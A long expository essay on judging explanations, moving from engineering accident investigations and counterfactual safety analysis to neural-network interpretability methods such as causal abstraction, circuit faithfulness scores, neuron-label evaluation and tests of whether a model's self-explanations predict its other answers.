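The investigation of Air France Flight 447 shows how an explanation can become more useful for redesign as investigators learn more. The plane crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009. Some commentators suggested lightning, but lightning strikes many planes each year and had not brought one down in more than 40 years. The plane's automatic fault messages pointed instead to the pitot tubes, the sensors that measure airspeed. Ice had blocked them, which made the autopilot disengage, and the plane later stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift.

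A team assembled by the BBC and the television series *Nova* worked out most of this before anyone retrieved the flight recorders. The team supposed that the severe stall and the turbulence had made it very hard for the pilots to recover. The recorders later showed that the pilots had never understood they were stalling, and so had never tried to recover.

This correction affects the choice of remedy. If the frozen sensors had been the whole explanation, better sensors would have been enough, and Airbus was already replacing them. If the pilots had recognised the stall but could not get out of it, they would mainly have needed practice. Since they did not recognise it, the case is stronger for a display that shows the angle at which the wings meet the air. Lowering the nose was the right response, but it could set off the stall warning again because the computer then started to receive usable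 readings. Over several minutes, one co-pilot also held his control stick back much of the time, and the other could not feel this because the two sticks moved independently.

Redesign utility may be less specific to engineering than its proponents claim, since a doctor who recommends a heart valve replacement also needs to predict how a modified system will behave. It also overlaps with accuracy, because an engineer who doesn't know about the separator or the friction will predict badly. But it concerns what someone can do with the factors in an explanation, rather than which factors are included, as accuracy does. Researchers can test it directly by changing a neural network.

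### How much detail to include

Nearly everything in a building has some effect on a joint, so an engineer who tried to include every influence in an explanation would never finish. *Mechanistic explanation in engineering science* (van Eck, 2015) examines how engineers choose the level of detail. They can describe an electric screwdriver by its effect, loosening or tightening screws, or by its full behaviour, converting electricity and human force into torque, heat and noise.

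The fuller description is more useful for improving a working product. In one of van Eck's examples, an electric wok heated its bowl unevenly because the circular channel holding the heating elements was too narrow. The designers had to know how the heat spread, not just that the wok produced heat. They made the bowl thicker and changed its shape.

The shorter description is often better for finding a fault. A car's brake lights should come on when the driver presses the pedal. If they stay off, a mechanic might check the lamp circuits and the connection to the pedal. If they are on when nobody is pressing the pedal, the mechanic would check the connection first. The lamps' heat is irrelevant in both cases.

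Once an engineer has located the fault, she needs more detail about that part but not about the rest. Van Eck calls this "local specificity and global abstraction". An explanation of the Pittsburgh failure must include the roughness of the slots and the friction on the bolts, but it can treat the rest of the building as two blocks that move apart in the cold. In *Validating function-based design methods* (2015), van Eck judges whole design methods by similar standards: whether they pick out the factors that make a difference and support answers to what-if questions.

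This advice depends on finding where to be specific. Engineers commonly begin with a coarse description and add detail where the fault seems to be. If that description is wrong about the location, they can learn a lot about an irrelevant part. In 2005 they had a specific explanation of a single bolt, but they needed an explanation of the type of connection.

### How strong the evidence is

González Barman's comparisons are weaker evidence for his ranking than they might appear, because he constructed the rival explanations himself. Anyone who removes a relevant factor from an explanation and then asks about that factor will find the altered version worse. Altering an explanation this way helps an engineer find weak points in her own account, but it doesn't show that the same virtue would distinguish between explanations that different engineers actually believed.

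The 2005 diagnosis and Samsung's first explanation are better evidence, because engineers believed them and acted on them. But these are few cases, and we know in hindsight which factors mattered. An engineer in 2005 could have added a dozen plausible factors to her explanation without including the right one.

The two cases also do not show that the procedure improves engineering, because WJE identified the friction years before González Barman published the procedure. A fair test would be to give several teams the same unsolved failure, teach the procedure to half of them, and compare how well their proposed repairs worked.

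Some safety researchers object more generally to "but-for" reasoning, in which an investigator looks for factors without which the accident would not have happened. For example, American investigators implied that Asiana Flight 214 would not have crashed but for a lack of pilot training. According to the criticisms summarised in *A novel probabilistic approach to counterfactual reasoning in system safety* (Ruiz-Tagle, Lopez-Droguett and Groth, 2022), investigators who reason this way tend to reduce a complicated event to a single chain of causes, and to look for departures from procedure but miss the underlying reasons. Ruiz-Tagle and colleagues themselves object that there is no rigorous way to compare one but-for claim with another.

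They still defend counterfactual reasoning. They attribute these faults to the qualitative, yes-or-no way investigators use it, and propose calculating probabilities instead. The investigator starts with a model of how the system's variables influence each other. She uses evidence from the accident to update her beliefs about background conditions, changes one factor in the model, and calculates how probable the accident would then have been.

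Suppose an accident happened after a safety barrier failed. The following figures are invented. Before the accident, the chance that maintenance was poor was 20 per cent. The barrier fails half the time under poor maintenance and a tenth of the time under good maintenance. The chance of an accident is then:

| | Barrier fails | Barrier works |
|---|---|---|
| Poor maintenance | 80% | 30% |
| Good maintenance | 40% | 5% |

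Since both the barrier failure and the accident are more likely under poor maintenance, the chance that maintenance was poor rises to

(0.2 × 0.5 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.4) ≈ 71 per cent.

If the barrier had worked, the chance of an accident would have been 0.71 × 0.30 + 0.29 × 0.05, or about 23 per cent. If maintenance had been good, the barrier would probably also have worked, and the chance would have been 0.1 × 0.40 + 0.9 × 0.05, or about 9 per cent. Better maintenance would therefore have helped more than a working barrier, which a yes-or-no question about each factor could not have shown.

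This reply deals well with the problem of comparison. Structural equations also avoid the single chain of causes, because they allow several factors to act together, as temperature and friction did in Pittsburgh. Incompleteness is harder to fix, because a calculation can't show the effect of friction if nobody has put friction into the model. The probabilities also need a source, which for a rare failure in an unusual building may be little more than expert judgement.

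### What carries over to networks

None of these engineering studies is about neural networks, so we need an argument for applying their lessons to networks. The case is strongest for deciding what an explanation is for before ranking it against others. An auditor who wants to know whether a loan model used an applicant's postcode is like the investigator of the steering shaft, because she has a specific question about the past and wants an answer that holds despite uncertainty in her measurements. A developer who wants to stop the model from using postcodes is more like the engineers in Pittsburgh. She needs to know every route by which the postcode affects the decision, because the model may keep using any route she misses.

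The 2005 diagnosis also has a plausible counterpart in language models. A developer might notice that a model answers one question falsely, blame a single bad training example, and correct only that answer. If the error has a more general cause, it will reappear in other answers. An explanation of one failure is therefore more useful if it also predicts which other inputs should fail, and the developer should test those inputs before concluding that the failure is isolated.

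Networks are easier to investigate in one respect, because a researcher can ablate or patch a network thousands of times and so test many what-if claims that an accident investigator has to leave to calculation or judgement. For example, nobody could rebuild the convention centre with smoother slots and cool it to −19 °C to see whether the floor held.

Finding the variables is much harder. The first step of González Barman's procedure assumes that the engineer knows which quantities to write equations about. Force, torque, temperature and friction were familiar long before anybody investigated these failures, but a researcher studying a trained network doesn't know in advance which combinations of weights and activations amount to a useful variable.

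Van Eck describes a method of reverse engineering that closely resembles ablation. Engineers take a product apart, form hypotheses about what each component does, and then remove components one at a time to see how the product's behaviour changes. They know from the start that the motor and the switch are separate components, but a researcher who ablates a neuron may be removing a piece of several mechanisms at once.

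A trained network also has no design drawings like those in Pittsburgh, which showed seats that the building lacked. Van Eck's advice to be specific about the fault and abstract about everything else assumes that the engineer knows how the device normally works. A network's developers know what they trained it to achieve, but training leaves no record of what each part is for.

The mechanics of steel is also well understood, so an engineer can trust the equation for the steering shaft at forces she has never tested. Researchers have no comparable theory to show that an explanation of a network that works for one set of prompts will work for the next, and adversarial examples are a reason to doubt it. It is therefore hard to claim an eightfold margin like the shaft's for such an explanation.

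The procedure can fail if the explanation uses the wrong variables. Someone who explains Network 2 with the equations h = (b OR c) and output = a AND h will correctly answer every what-if question about the inputs. Her explanation will also do better than a version that leaves out the window. But Network 2 has no unit that holds h, so she could recommend repairing a unit that doesn't exist.

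## Faithfulness to the computation the network performs

The explanation of Network 2 in terms of h would convince most people, even though the network never computes h. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's faithfulness from its plausibility, which is how well it convinces people. It gives the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation of that prediction. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind to give her, because she would act on reasons the model never used.

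### Why people cannot judge faithfulness by eye

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people's opinions of an explanation should play no part in measuring its faithfulness. Anyone who could tell by looking whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. Comparing the explanation with reasons people have written doesn't help either, because those reasons describe what the model ought to do, and when the model makes a mistake, the explanation should account for that mistake.

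Better decisions by users are not evidence that an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users trust the sensible-looking highlights more, so they make better decisions. But the highlighted words have nothing to do with the prediction, and someone who deleted them to see how the prediction changed would find the explanation useless for what-if questions.

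Existing tests of faithfulness rest on assumptions that Jacovi and Goldberg state but do not defend. One is that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way, and Networks 1 and 2 are a counterexample. Another is that the parts of an input contribute independently, which would justify erasing them one at a time to see which matter. The alarm violates this assumption. When it is armed and both the door and the window are open, closing only one of them does not stop it, but closing both does.

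An explanation that people can follow will usually simplify a large model, so a search will nearly always find an input where the explanation and the model disagree. Jacovi and Goldberg thought researchers were spending too much effort on such counterexamples. They wanted researchers to measure how faithful a method is on particular tasks and kinds of input, so that users can decide whether it is faithful enough. For example, an explanation of a loan model might be reliable for salaried applicants but poor for self-employed ones, and a bank could still use it for salaried applicants.

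### Matching the steps as well as the outputs

Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish behavioural from explanatory faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful, over some range of inputs, to the extent that the intermediate values it gives for each layer closely match the model's activations at that layer. The explanation in terms of h is behaviourally faithful to both alarm networks but explanatorily faithful only to Network 1.

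This definition is hard to apply directly, because "door or window open" is not an activation. Somebody has to say which part of the network holds that value, and in a language model it may be spread over hundreds of units. Causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal model correctly describes a more detailed one, makes this match part of the explanation and tests it by intervention:

1. Write the explanation as variables with structural equations.
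2. Match each variable to a part of the network, and say how to translate that part's activations into the variable's values.
3. Choose two inputs, a base and a source. Work out what the explanation gives for the base if one variable takes the value it has for the source.
4. Run the network on the base, with the matched activations patched in from the source run.
5. Check whether the two outputs agree, and repeat with other pairs.

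The swap is called an interchange intervention. When used to test an existing network, it is ordinary patching with a prediction of the result. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) also trains a network to pass the test, so that it acquires the structure a researcher wants.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) illustrate it with addition in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods. Suppose a language model adds two-digit numbers by carrying the one. The base is 17 + 25, where 7 + 5 produces a carry, and the source is 30 + 47, where 0 + 7 does not. If the researcher has found the activations that hold the carry, overwriting them in the base run with their values from the source run should make the model answer 32 instead of 42.

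Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, express perfect agreement as

τ(Run(N_i)) = Run(E_ω(i)),

where N is the network, E the explanation, i an intervention on the network, ω(i) the corresponding intervention on the explanation, and τ the translation from activations to variables. Changing the network, running it and translating the result must give the same answer as making the corresponding change to the explanation and running that. The explanation and the network then agree on what-if questions about internal states as well as on what actually happens.

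A variable in the explanation need not correspond to a single unit in the network. In one example, a small network detects whether two inputs x₁ and x₂ are equal. One hidden unit holds x₁ − x₂ if that is positive and 0 otherwise, and another does the same for x₂ − x₁. The inputs are equal exactly when the two units hold the same value, so neither unit is enough alone. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) sets out the general case, in which the match divides the network's variables into separate groups, one for each variable in the explanation and one for the remaining variables.

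### The test on two small networks

Exact agreement is rare in trained networks, so researchers report the share of pairs that agree, which *Causal Abstraction* uses as a measure of approximate abstraction. This share is the interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA:

IIA = (1/|D|) Σ 1[E(b; X ← X_s) = N(b; Π ← Π_s)].

The sum runs over all pairs of a base b and a source s in the test set D. X_s is the value of the variable X when the explanation runs on s, and Π_s is the value of the matched activations when the network runs on s. The bracket equals 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 if they don't.

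The alarm has eight possible inputs and therefore 64 pairs of inputs. The explanation predicts that replacing h with h′, its value on the source input, will make the output a AND h′. Network 1 computes exactly this, so the prediction is correct for all 64 pairs.

Network 2 has no unit for h, so suppose we match h to u and v together. Overwriting both leaves nothing from the base in the hidden layer, so the network repeats its output for the source, a′ AND h′. That differs from the prediction when something is open in the source and the alarm is armed in only one of the two inputs. Something is open in the source in 48 of the 64 pairs, and a and a′ differ in half of those, so the network's output differs from the prediction on 24 pairs and matches it on 40.

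For example, suppose the alarm is unarmed and everything is shut in the base, while the alarm is armed and the door is open in the source. The explanation predicts silence, because an open door does not trigger an unarmed alarm. But Network 2 receives u = 1 from the source and sounds the alarm.

| What we overwrite | Agreement on all 64 pairs | On the 12 where the output should change | On the 52 where it should not |
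|---|---|---|---|
| h in Network 1 | 64 | 12 | 52 |
| u and v in Network 2 | 40 | 9 | 31 |
| u alone in Network 2 | 44 | 4 | 40 |
| Nothing, in either network | 52 | 0 | 52 |

An intervention that overwrites nothing scores 52 out of 64, or 81 per cent, because most swaps should not affect the output. An IIA of 81 per cent is therefore no evidence of faithfulness here. A score needs a baseline and a sensible choice of pairs. Mueller and colleagues similarly warn that careless sampling of inputs can leave out the pairs that matter most.

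No other match would make the explanation of Network 2 faithful. When a = 0, both u and v are 0 regardless of the door and window, so the hidden layer does not contain the value of h.

### How much of the behaviour a circuit keeps

For a circuit, faithfulness usually means something less demanding: the share of the network's performance that survives when a researcher ablates everything outside the circuit. Mueller and colleagues define it as

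f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)),

where m measures performance, N is the full network, C is the network with only the circuit intact, and ∅ is the network with everything ablated. If the full network scores 4, the ablated one 1 and the circuit 3.4, then f = 2.4/3 = 0.8. Scores can also be negative. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports −0.12 for a GPT-2 circuit tested on the same sentence pattern that the researchers had used to find it.

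The best-known circuit is the one that completes the sentence about John, Mary and the bottle of milk. Wang, Variengien and colleagues found it in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model (*Interpretability in the Wild*, 2022). It contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some detect that "John" occurs twice, others turn attention away from "John", and others copy the remaining name to the output. Wang and colleagues measured performance by how much higher the model scored "Mary" than "John", a gap that averaged 3.56 over many such sentences. When they replaced the activations outside the circuit with averages, the gap fell by 0.46, so the circuit kept 87 per cent of the performance.

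The model's feed-forward layers, which process each position in the text separately, were left running and unexplained. The model can't do the task if all of these layers after the first are ablated. The 26 heads therefore explain only how attention contributes to the task, and the score is weak evidence about the rest of the computation.

A circuit can also have a high score and still omit parts that the network uses. Consider Network 2 only on inputs where the alarm is armed and both the door and the window are open. Unit u alone gives the right output, so a circuit that contains only u is perfectly faithful there, although v does the same job. Wang and colleagues' test of completeness catches this. It removes the same set of components K from the circuit C and from the full model M, and requires

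|F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)|

to be small for every K inside the circuit, where F is average performance. If we remove u, the circuit has nothing left, but Network 2 still sounds the alarm through v.

"Interpretability in the Wild" tests whether its circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small is complete by removing the same attention heads from the circuit and the full model, then comparing their performance. The two performed similarly when the researchers removed random sets of heads or all the heads of one kind. But when they searched for the sets that produced the largest gaps, they found differences of up to 3.09 in the logit difference between the correct and incorrect names, nearly as large as the full model's average logit difference of 3.56. The circuit is therefore incomplete, and the researchers could not say what most of these sets had in common.

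Minimality guards against the opposite fault of including parts that do nothing. For every component, there must be some set K such that removing both the component and K gives noticeably different performance from removing K alone. All 26 heads passed, though for some the difference was only about 1 per cent of the original performance.

Wang and colleagues also tried a simpler circuit that left out the backup heads and the heads that push against the right answer. Its performance was within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than their main circuit's, so choosing by faithfulness score would have favoured it, even though random removals showed that it was less complete.

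A prediction drawn from the explanation provides better evidence for it. If the model finds the answer by looking for the repeated name, repeating both names should make it err more often. When the researchers inserted "Mary had a good day" into the passage, the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. An extra sentence about John had no such effect. The researchers acknowledge that someone could have thought of this test without the circuit, and that some heads behaved in these passages in ways their explanation doesn't cover.

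### Comparing methods for finding circuits

The heads that push against the right answer raise a problem for the score itself, because leaving them out can make a circuit perform better than the model. Mueller and colleagues therefore use two measures. If C_k is the circuit that a method finds when it may keep a share k of the network's connections, then

CPR = ∫₀¹ f(C_k) dk and CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(C_k)| dk.

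A method scores well on CPR, the circuit performance ratio, by finding whatever helps with the task. CMD, the circuit–model distance, is 0 when circuits of every size perform as the model does, and it increases when they do either better or worse. Mueller and colleagues count both as measures of faithfulness, but think CMD may be more useful for explaining the full algorithm behind a behaviour. They estimate both from ten circuit sizes.

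On the sentences about names, random circuits in GPT-2 had a CMD of 0.75, while the best method's circuits had a CMD of 0.02. The gap was just as wide for arithmetic in Llama-3.1 8B, where the best methods reached 0.00. On the harder set of school science questions, no method found a circuit in Llama with a CMD below 0.18. The most reliable methods overall used gradients to estimate the effect of patching each connection.

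The benchmark also includes a network trained to contain a known circuit, so a method's results can be checked against the right answer. Methods are scored by the probability that they rank a connection from the true circuit above one from outside it. The best method scored 0.81. Patching every connection individually, the best method on GPT-2, scored 0.28, below the 0.44 of random guesses. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they gave it too few examples, and that testing connections one at a time misses their joint effects. The comparison is loose because the networks differ, but it is a reason not to treat a low CMD as proof that a method has found the real mechanism.

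*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) edits reference circuits to make rivals of equal size, then compares the circuits' faithfulness scores with how well they reproduce the model's behaviour on new examples. The worse circuit sometimes got the higher score, and in some cases a rival scored higher than the known mechanism despite reproducing much less of the behaviour.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that most studies keep all the outgoing connections of a chosen component, so the circuit's faithfulness score includes the effect of connections left out of the explanation. An average score can also hide failures on individual inputs. A circuit may match the model on average even if it is too confident on half the prompts and not confident enough on the rest. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, runs six kinds of test because a single score can change with the ablation method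 and can even reverse the ranking of the methods being compared.

These faults matter more when a program searches for high scores. *MechRL* (2026) trains a program to remove connections from GPT-2 small and rewards it for keeping the outputs close to the original. The same program finds circuits for twelve behaviours, and for another that was not in its training. This saves labour, but if the reward can favour a worse circuit, a better search will find more circuits that score higher than they should.

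### Searching for a match

A circuit shows which components matter but not what their values represent. To test a claim about what they represent, a researcher must use interchange interventions and find the activations that match each variable in the explanation. A common method, distributed alignment search, learns a rotation of a layer's activations so that a few of the new coordinates represent the variable and swapping them gives the outputs that the explanation predicts. The researcher then measures IIA on held-out pairs.

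Mueller and colleagues compared this method with selecting neurons and with selecting features from a sparse autoencoder. The table gives the IIA in the best layer.

| Model and variable | Alignment search | Selected neurons | Selected autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B, answer to an easy science question | 99% | 100% | 94% |
| Llama-3.1 8B, position of that answer in the list | 84% | 82% | 67% |
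| Llama-3.1 8B, carry in addition | 65% | 58% | 55% |
| Gemma-2 2B, carry in addition | 35% | 43% | 44% |

The autoencoder features did no better overall than plain neurons, which is disappointing because the features are much easier to label. The scores for the carry were low with every method. This could mean either that these models don't add by carrying the one, or that they do but store the carry in a form that none of the methods could find.

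*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows why it is dangerous to allow a more flexible match than a rotation. It proves that if the match can be any reversible function of a layer's activations, then under fairly mild assumptions every algorithm that solves a task matches every network that solves it. The test would then pass any explanation that gets the outputs right.

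We can see roughly how this happens by altering Network 2 so that its hidden layer also keeps a trace of a, b and c, too weak to affect the output. A sufficiently complicated match could use the trace to identify the input and compute h. After a swap, it could set the hidden layer to whatever activations make the network give the predicted output. The match would then be doing the computation that the explanation attributes to the network, so the score would rise from 40 to 64 out of 64 even though the network still never uses h.

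The theorem does not cover the unaltered Network 2, because that network's hidden layer loses information about the door and the window when the alarm is off. The theorem assumes that no layer loses information about the input and that each layer can be set to produce any possible output. Sutter and colleagues show that, ignoring rounding, the first assumption almost certainly holds for untrained transformers, the type of network behind most language models. So large networks probably don't lose information in the way that exempts Network 2.

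Their experiments suggest that this problem arises in practice. They tested an algorithm for the task with two names on several Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. With a flexible match, IIA reached 100 per cent in untrained models with random weights. The two smallest models also matched the algorithm well after training, though they never learned the task. In small networks for comparing pairs of inputs, IIA exceeded 80 per cent with random weights.

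Philosophers met this difficulty earlier. An early account held that a physical system runs a program if some mapping connects the system's states to the program's. Critics replied that this made running a program trivial, because so many mappings are possible. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe how Chalmers responded by requiring the causal relations among the system's parts to match the program's structure. Causal abstraction makes that requirement precise, but Sutter and colleagues' theorem shows that even the precise version can be trivial unless the allowed mappings are restricted.

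### Limiting the match

The simplest limit is to allow only linear matches, such as rotations, and Sutter and colleagues accept that their theorem does not apply to those. In the largest model they tested, a linear match improved as the model learned the task with two names, while a flexible one was nearly perfect from the start. This supports the linear limit, but a linear match could miss information that some networks appear to store non-linearly. To choose the match, a researcher needs to know how the network stores information, which is part of what the test was meant to find out.

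Linear matches can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes an imaginary English language model with one extra neuron that records whether the subject of a sentence is male or female but has no outgoing connections. Suppose, using invented figures, that this neuron's value is −3 for "man" and +3 for "woman". Another direction in the same layer has the value −1 for a singular subject and +1 for a plural one, and controls whether the verb is singular or plural. A linear match can treat the sum of the two values as one variable, which is −4 for "the man" and +2 for "the woman". Replacing the man's sum with the woman's raises it by 6, split equally between the two directions, so the value that controls the verb rises from −1 to +2 and the model writes "are".

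It now looks as if the subject's gender controls whether the verb is plural, but the model never uses the extra neuron. In this example an ordinary run would expose the mistake, since the model still writes "the woman is". But the same paper also reports such parasite features in real models, in grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear matches only slightly more flexible than rotations. It concludes that passing the interchange test is necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. Wu and colleagues had earlier defended related interventions, arguing that it is not always a fault to use directions a model doesn't normally use. That may be true if the aim is only to control the model, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know what the model does without intervention.

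Another safeguard is to repeat the search on a copy of the network with random weights. If a match does equally well there, its accuracy is not evidence about what training produced, much as the alarm's 52 out of 64 was not evidence about h. This test detects matches that are too flexible, but there is still no agreed rule for how much accuracy is needed to justify a given amount of complexity.

Geiger, Harding and Icard think these questions are best approached through generalisation and prediction, and an experiment in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* supports this view. The match's accuracy fell sharply when the test sentences contained names absent from its training data. However, the matches that scored over 80 per cent on random networks also did so on held-out examples from the same distribution as the training data. A researcher who wants to detect a match that performs the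 computation itself should therefore test it on kinds of input that it was not trained on.

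## Precision in predicting the network's output

An explanation can agree with a network's computation and still be too vague to predict its output. "The output depends partly on the door" is true of both alarm networks, but it doesn't predict the output for any of the eight inputs, so no single run could refute it. The rule "output = a AND b" is far more precise. It is wrong because it leaves out the window, but it gives a definite output for every input and is right about seven of the eight. Testing the network with the alarm armed, the door shut and the window open would reveal the mistake.

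An explanation is more precise the more it rules out, and it is correct if nothing it rules out happens. People usually need explanations that are both precise and correct. Someone who wants to know whether she can sleep with the window open learns nothing from a vague claim about noise, and a precise but false rule that predicts a quiet night misleads her.

Vague explanations are also more likely to be right by luck. Suppose a model has to choose one of four cities, three of them European. If it chooses at random, the prediction that it will choose a European city has a 75 per cent chance of being right, but a prediction that names the city has only a 25 per cent chance. Correct specific predictions are therefore better evidence for an explanation than correct vague ones.

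### One label made broader and narrower

Suppose a feature activates only on "Saturday" and "Sunday". A researcher who doesn't know this tests several labels on 1,000 sentences. Each day of the week appears in 20 of them, another 240 contain some other word about time, such as "month", and the remaining 620 contain no word about time. The feature is active in 40 sentences.

A label gives a false alarm when it covers a sentence that does not activate the feature. It misses a case when the feature activates on a sentence that the label does not cover.

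| Label | Sentences covered | False alarms | Missed cases | Share of covered sentences that activate the feature | Share of activations covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words about time | 380 | 340 | 0 | 11% | 100% |
| Days of the week | 140 | 100 | 0 | 29% | 100% |
| Days of the weekend | 40 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Sunday | 20 | 0 | 20 | 100% | 50% |
| Monday | 20 | 20 | 40 | 0% | 0% |

Machine-learning researchers call the last two columns precision and recall. Narrowing the label removes false alarms until the label fits the feature, and narrowing it further adds missed cases. Narrowness alone doesn't guarantee precision, since "Monday" is as narrow as "Sunday" but wrong about every sentence it covers.

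A label can be broad without being vague. "Words about time" is broad, but it clearly covers "month", so a researcher can reject the label if "month" doesn't activate the feature. "Things related to the weekend" is vaguer, because it's unclear whether it covers "brunch" or "football". If "brunch" doesn't activate the feature, a defender of the label can reply that the label doesn't cover that word.

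### Scoring labels by predicting activations

In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to write labels for about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 small. GPT-4 then used each label to predict the neuron's activations on ten excerpts of text, five containing the neuron's strongest activations and five chosen at random. The label's score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

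*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) explains why this score can miss false alarms. Suppose a neuron activates only on "2000" but is labelled "the years 2000 and 2001". The label will get a perfect score unless one of the five random excerpts mentions 2001. If one excerpt in 1,000 does, the chance of catching the mistake is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5 per cent. In a test that deliberately includes both years, the label would be wrong half the time.

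They ran that kind of test on 300 neurons whose labels had scored at least 0.8. To look for false alarms, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted each label and put them into sentences. To look for missed cases, they searched a large body of text for anything that activated the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether the label covered it.

On average, a neuron activated on 64 per cent of the examples its label covered, and the label covered 50 per cent of the examples that activated the neuron. One neuron labelled "days of the week" activated on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also activated in a sentence about Philadelphia. Among these 300 labels, those with higher original scores did not tend to do better on the new test (the correlation was −0.1).

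Many of the labels were also too vague to test cleanly. Over 30 per cent of the labels in the full set contained the phrase "related to". Another label, "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", may or may not cover question marks. Huang and colleagues left ambiguous sentences out of their tests, so their figures don't reflect the full effect of vagueness. They suggest that explanations may be better written in a programming language than in English. That would work well for days of the weekend, which a one-line program can pick out, but nobody knows how to write a short program that picks out sarcasm.

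### Intervening on the feature

A label can fit a neuron's activations perfectly even if the model doesn't use the neuron. Huang and colleagues ran interchange interventions to test whether the model uses it. For example, the researcher gives the model the prompt "The year after 2023 is" and overwrites the neuron's activation with its value from "The year after 2000 is". If the model uses the neuron to represent the year, it should now output "2001".

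They never found a single neuron that could change an answer like this, so they tested groups of neurons. For a concept such as numbers or locations, they chose the neurons with the highest-scoring labels that mentioned it and swapped all of their activations at once. On most tasks this worked no better than swapping the same number of random neurons. Choosing neurons by labels about numbers worked better than choosing at random, but still much worse than choosing them by how closely their activations tracked the relevant words. In the first layer, the top 20 per cent of neurons by that measure accounted for 80 per cent of the effect of swapping the whole layer.

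This result is partly due to the choice of neurons as the unit. A concept is usually spread over many neurons, which explains why no single neuron was enough. But this doesn't explain why the labels did so much worse than the activations at picking out a useful group of neurons, so the result must also be partly due to the labels.

Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, combine both kinds of test in four scores for each label:

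- Clarity: a language model writes sentences that fit the label, and the researchers check whether these activate the feature more strongly than ordinary text does.
- Responsiveness: the model rates existing sentences for whether they fit the label, and the researchers compare the activations of those that do with those that don't.
- Purity: using the same rated sentences, this measures whether the strongest activations occur only on sentences that fit.
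- Faithfulness: the researchers scale the feature's activation up or down and check whether the network writes more text that fits the label.

Clarity and responsiveness both equal |2P − 1|, where P is the probability that a sentence that fits the label activates the feature more strongly than one that does not. A label with no connection to the feature has P = 0.5 and scores 0. The faithfulness score is

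max(R_best − R₀, 0) / (1 − R₀),

where R₀ is the share of continuations that fit the label when the feature is set to zero, and R_best is the highest share at any other setting. If 10 per cent fit at zero and 28 per cent fit at the best setting, the score is 0.18/0.9 = 0.2. This is narrower than faithfulness to the network's computation, because it only concerns whether the feature can promote the concept in its label.

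One feature in their study responds to the expression "under someone's belt", as in "with three wins under her belt", but was labelled "belt". Clarity was low because sentences written to fit the label, presumably about leather and trousers, did not activate the feature strongly. Responsiveness and purity were still high, because belts of any kind are rare in ordinary text, so a sample of it contains few sentences where the label would wrongly predict activation. The error in the label "the years 2000 and 2001" went undetected for the same reason.

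Puri and colleagues scored 1,000 randomly chosen neurons or sparse autoencoder features at a time. The results below are for the language model Gemma-2 2B. Neuronpedia is a public website that hosts feature labels.

| What they labelled | Source of labels | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | Puri and colleagues | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| Features, dictionary of 16,000 | Puri and colleagues | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
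| Features, dictionary of 16,000 | Neuronpedia | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| Features, dictionary of 65,000 | Neuronpedia | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.13 |

Clarity is the score most sensitive to a label that is slightly too broad. Autoencoder features score lower on clarity than neurons do, and lower still with the larger dictionary. Puri and colleagues suspect that a larger dictionary splits concepts more finely, which makes each feature harder to describe in words. If so, more specific features produce more precise explanations only if the labels become more specific too.

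The low faithfulness scores are harder to interpret. The measure ignores features that suppress a concept, and it does not check whether the altered text still makes sense. A label can also correctly describe what activates a feature without describing how the feature affects the output. For example, a feature that detects opening brackets might make the model more likely to write a closing bracket later. The label "opening brackets" would then predict the feature's activations well, but strengthening the feature would not produce more opening brackets.

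Puri and colleagues' results fit this explanation. In one comparison, labels based on the words that a feature directly promotes in the output scored higher than the researchers' own labels for faithfulness (0.29 against 0.21) but lower for clarity (0.38 against 0.57). Someone who wants to know which inputs activate a feature may therefore need a different label from someone who wants to know what amplifying it does.

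### Predicting a model from its own explanation

Users of a chatbot rarely see its features, but they can ask it why it gave an answer. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, tested whether such explanations help people predict the model's other answers, which they call counterfactual simulatability. The test works as follows:

1. The model answers a question and explains the answer.
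2. A language model writes related questions that the explanation seems to bear on.
3. A reader uses the explanation to infer how the model will answer each one, or marks the question as undetermined.
4. The model answers the related questions, and the researchers compare its answers with the reader's predictions.

In one case, GPT-4 answered "yes" when asked whether it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca, and explained that people in Morocco do not commonly eat pork. A reader would expect it to answer "yes" again when asked whether pork belly is hard to find there, but it answered "no". Although the explanation was reasonable as a comment on Moroccan food, it was misleading about how GPT-4 would answer a related question.

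If C* is the set of related questions for which the explanation settles an answer, h(x) is the reader's prediction for question x, and M(x) is the model's actual answer, then

simulation precision = (1/|C*|) Σ 1[h(x) = M(x)],

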